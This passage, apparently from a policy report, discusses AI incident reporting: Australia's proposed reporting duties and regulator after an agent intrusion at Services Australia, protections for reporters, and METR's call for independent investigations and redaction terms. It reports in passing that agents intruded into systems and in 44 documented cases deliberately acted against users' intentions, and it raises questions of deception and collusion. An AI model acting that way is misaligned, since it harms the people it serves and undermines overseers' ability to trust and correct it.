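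Lawmakers have reasons not to prescribe exact fields. The technical standards are unfinished, and a field named in a 2026 law might be obsolete by 2028. A more durable rule would specify the result, requiring a company to be able to trace the harmful action in any reportable incident to a running agent, its credential, the person or organisation it acted for, and any order to stop it. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a test that an auditor could adapt, in which a company picks one consequential action from the previous week and tries to explain it using only the records it already has.

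### Australia's proposals

Australia is considering broader duties because of the Medicare case. On 10 November 2026, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents. Unlike the EU's Article 73, this could cover an incident that caused no serious harm. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

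The recommendations ask the government to "consider" reporting rules and to explore options for changing the criminal law, though some press accounts describe these measures as already decided. One option is an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The reporting deadline was still undecided, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

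Developers may be willing to accept a duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome one for intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They currently decide for themselves whether to disclose these intrusions. A common rule would at least stop a company that reports promptly from looking worse than one that says nothing.

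The threat of prosecution could discourage the reports that the government wants. An engineer who finds a near miss may hesitate to write it down if the record could later support a criminal case. Another recommendation is therefore for the government to explore protections for people and companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The recommendation compares these protections to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that a company shares about a cyberattack.

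Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that mandatory reporting can coexist with fair treatment of the people who report. EU law makes some safety reports mandatory and others voluntary, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects people who report honest mistakes. The comparison is encouraging, but removing names may work less well for AI. Many airlines fly similar aircraft, so removing a name can hide the source of a report, but so few companies train the most capable AI models that a description of the model may identify the developer.

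The Australian government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the proposed duties address what went wrong inside Services Australia.

### Who should investigate?

When an operator writes its own incident report, readers have to rely on the evidence it chooses to include. In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR's earlier study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

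METR wants such an investigation to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. METR also wants it to examine the root cause, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

Investigators could answer many of the first group of questions from complete transcripts and interviews with staff. The second group requires deeper access, and METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests removing part of the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. This would be much stronger evidence than a developer's impression of the cause, but retraining a large model could be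 very expensive.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was closer to the narrower kind, and OpenAI redacted part of the method behind one of its estimates.

Air accident investigation is a more demanding model. Investigators have legal powers to obtain wreckage, recordings and documents, and the airline cannot choose which parts of a flight recording they hear. Similar powers over AI developers would stop a company from refusing access or choosing which transcripts investigators see first. The researchers at OpenAI needed the message board to discover that their first set of transcripts was incomplete, and a company with something to hide might not have supplied both.

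However, legal powers cannot recover evidence that no one kept, so a public investigator would have faced the same missing timestamps and partly erased transcripts. Investigators would also need expertise and computing power that few government bodies have. An AI developer's records may also contain customers' data, trade secrets and details of unpatched flaws in other companies' software.

While access remains voluntary, a developer that expects an outside investigator to publish everything may not invite one, leaving the public with only the company's own account. That is a practical reason not to demand too much, but it weakens as the terms become more generous to the company. If the company can select the evidence and remove any inconvenient finding, an outside investigation may give its account more credibility than it deserves.

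The company and the investigators could agree on redaction terms before the investigators see any records. The company could remove personal data, working credentials, unpatched vulnerabilities and specified trade secrets, but not findings that merely embarrass it. The published report would mark each redaction and give its category, and the investigators would be free to say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. A regulator could receive the complete version. These terms would protect most of the company's legitimate secrets and make it harder to present a heavily edited report as independent.
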